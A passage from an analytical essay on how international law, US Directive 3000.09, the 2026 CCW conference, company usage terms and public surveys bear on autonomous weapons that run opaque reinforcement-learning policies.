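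The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* dates the first of these proposals to 12 May 2021, when the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its 2026 legal paper repeats this wording, but the paper's opening summary refers to weapons whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Adding "functioning" matters for an opaque policy because a military might predict a frozen policy's effects well enough for a narrow task, but it could not claim to understand how the network functions. Even then, the word "sufficiently" leaves some room, because neither version defines how much understanding is enough.

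The ICRC also wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that these weapons endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers, and that police forces and armed groups could acquire and misuse them. Its proposals would therefore outlaw an RL policy that attacked infantry, even if engineers could explain the policy's decisions.

The July draft by the government experts in Geneva was less strict. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons if people could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Another paragraph required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The draft also called for testing in realistic and varied environments, and for the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be "adequately predictable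 and reliable". It did not ban targeting people, and the experts had dropped an earlier provision limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

An opaque policy might pass the draft's tests of prediction, but explainability is a serious obstacle. A black box could meet that requirement if a record of the drone's inputs and outputs counts as an explanation, but present methods probably could not meet it if someone must be able to say why the policy attacked one lorry and not another. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the report that the experts adopted in September heavily watered down, so the July wording shows what many states were prepared to discuss more than what all of them accepted.

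China's 2022 working paper for the same experts uses a much narrower test. It treats an autonomous weapon as unacceptable if it is lethal, operates entirely without human control, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, as the wording suggests, the definition excludes an opaque policy that humans can stop, as well as one that nobody can stop but that no longer learns. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all five features, so the definition restricts very little that a military is likely to build.

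US Directive 3000.09 does not ban opaque policies either. Its 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Developers must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and most new types need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive also calls for technologies that relevant staff can audit and explain, but only as far as the consequences of a failure warrant. Officials could therefore approve an opaque RL policy if they found its test record and its limits convincing. The requirement to test against adaptive enemies is demanding, and KataGo's defeats show why it is needed.

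These are the terms of the 2023 directive, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update by early September 2026. A directive is easier to change than a treaty, and other countries cannot enforce it. Its requirements can still be more useful in practice than a more strictly worded treaty with no testing procedure, because they specify what evidence developers must produce and who must approve it.

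### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC renewed their call for binding rules. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes them as saying the conference planned for November offered "the clearest path available".

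The conference ended on 21 November without agreement to negotiate a treaty. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument", and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding (Jurist).

The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Jurist reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. This support is broad, but a state that is open to negotiations has not committed itself to any particular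 rule.

Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, describes how the proposal became weaker overnight. It began as a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Supporters then dropped the commitment to a protocol and offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" instead. At around 2 a.m., the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30 a.m., after further Russian objections, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

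The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, nevertheless called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, because the experts now have a deadline and permission to write a text as well as discuss one, but the United States and Russia can each still block the text or prevent it from becoming binding.

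The outcome leaves opaque RL policies subject to the general laws of war and any rules their own governments set. States that want further rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, as they did for landmines. They agreed on restrictions within the CCW in 1980 and strengthened them in 1996, but most states found these inadequate and banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty in 1997. A similar treaty could set a standard without Russia's consent, but it would not bind countries that stayed out.

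A ban on opaque policies would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines. A drone that runs readable rules can look identical to one that runs an RL policy, and a military can replace the software after an inspection. Verifying limits on where drones may be used and what they may target would depend less on access to their software, because investigators can often establish where an attack took place and what it hit.

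### Promises by leaders and companies

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Even a written version would have needed to define "involved", because the word covers both an operator who approves each attack and a commander who launches a drone and then loses contact with it.

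Companies can also set limits on how militaries use their products. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, mention a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, over restrictions Anthropic wanted on military use, including a ban on use in fully autonomous weapons. According to press coverage, the talks had broken down by the start of March 2026.

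The dispute is more relevant to a drone whose mission a language model directs than to a small flight policy, because the companies behind the air-combat agents train their own policies. A military can also look for another supplier if one refuses. A company's terms are therefore a useful extra check when few others can supply an equally good system, but they are a poor substitute for rules that apply to every supplier.

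### What the public accepts

Jungherr and colleagues had the polling company Ipsos survey 9,000 people online in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five European Union countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and the AI's independence varied within each group. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

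That last system, which kills autonomously, received the least support in all nine countries. Its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper at one point gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) In the other eight countries, the average response was therefore not a clear rejection.

People's views of AI in general predicted their answers better than moral objections to autonomous weapons did. Across the six uses together, support was 0.45 points higher for each additional point in how beneficial people thought AI was for society, and 0.17 points higher for each additional point of willingness to use military force. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with support across the six uses. It did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system,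 but only about a quarter as strongly as belief in AI's benefits predicted higher support.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may want their own country to have a dangerous technology if its rivals will have it. This motive would resemble the military pressure Sparrow described. The survey cannot confirm this explanation, because it recorded each person's views only once and did not test what caused them. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people might answer differently.

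The survey's wording limits what it can show about an opaque RL policy. Respondents judged a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", which implies that it attacks the right targets. The question did not mention civilians, error rates or a policy that nobody can explain. A respondent could reasonably approve of this system and still oppose a drone that wrongly attacks once in every hundred encounters. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have drawn more principled opposition.

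AI researchers may be more sceptical. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found that they overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They were less opposed to work on other military uses, especially logistics. These researchers know more than the public about how learned systems fail. But the question was partly about what their own profession should do, and they answered it before the war in Ukraine made armed drones familiar.

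Public opinion has some legal relevance through the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision that protects people under the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases treaties do not cover. Campaigners could cite the low rating for autonomous killing in all nine countries. Their opponents could reply that the average person in most of those countries still found it at least moderately appropriate. A survey average is also a crude measure of conscience, since it counts passing impressions and considered moral convictions equally.

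Surveys are better evidence of what governments could do without losing public support. The nine-country results suggest that a rule requiring human approval for lethal attacks would be popular, and that a government that dropped it might face less resistance than campaigners hope. Surveys cannot show how often a learned policy will attack civilians, or whether a commander took the precautions the law requires. They could help settle how much risk to bystanders a democracy should accept to protect its own soldiers, but only if pollsters told respondents what the risk was.
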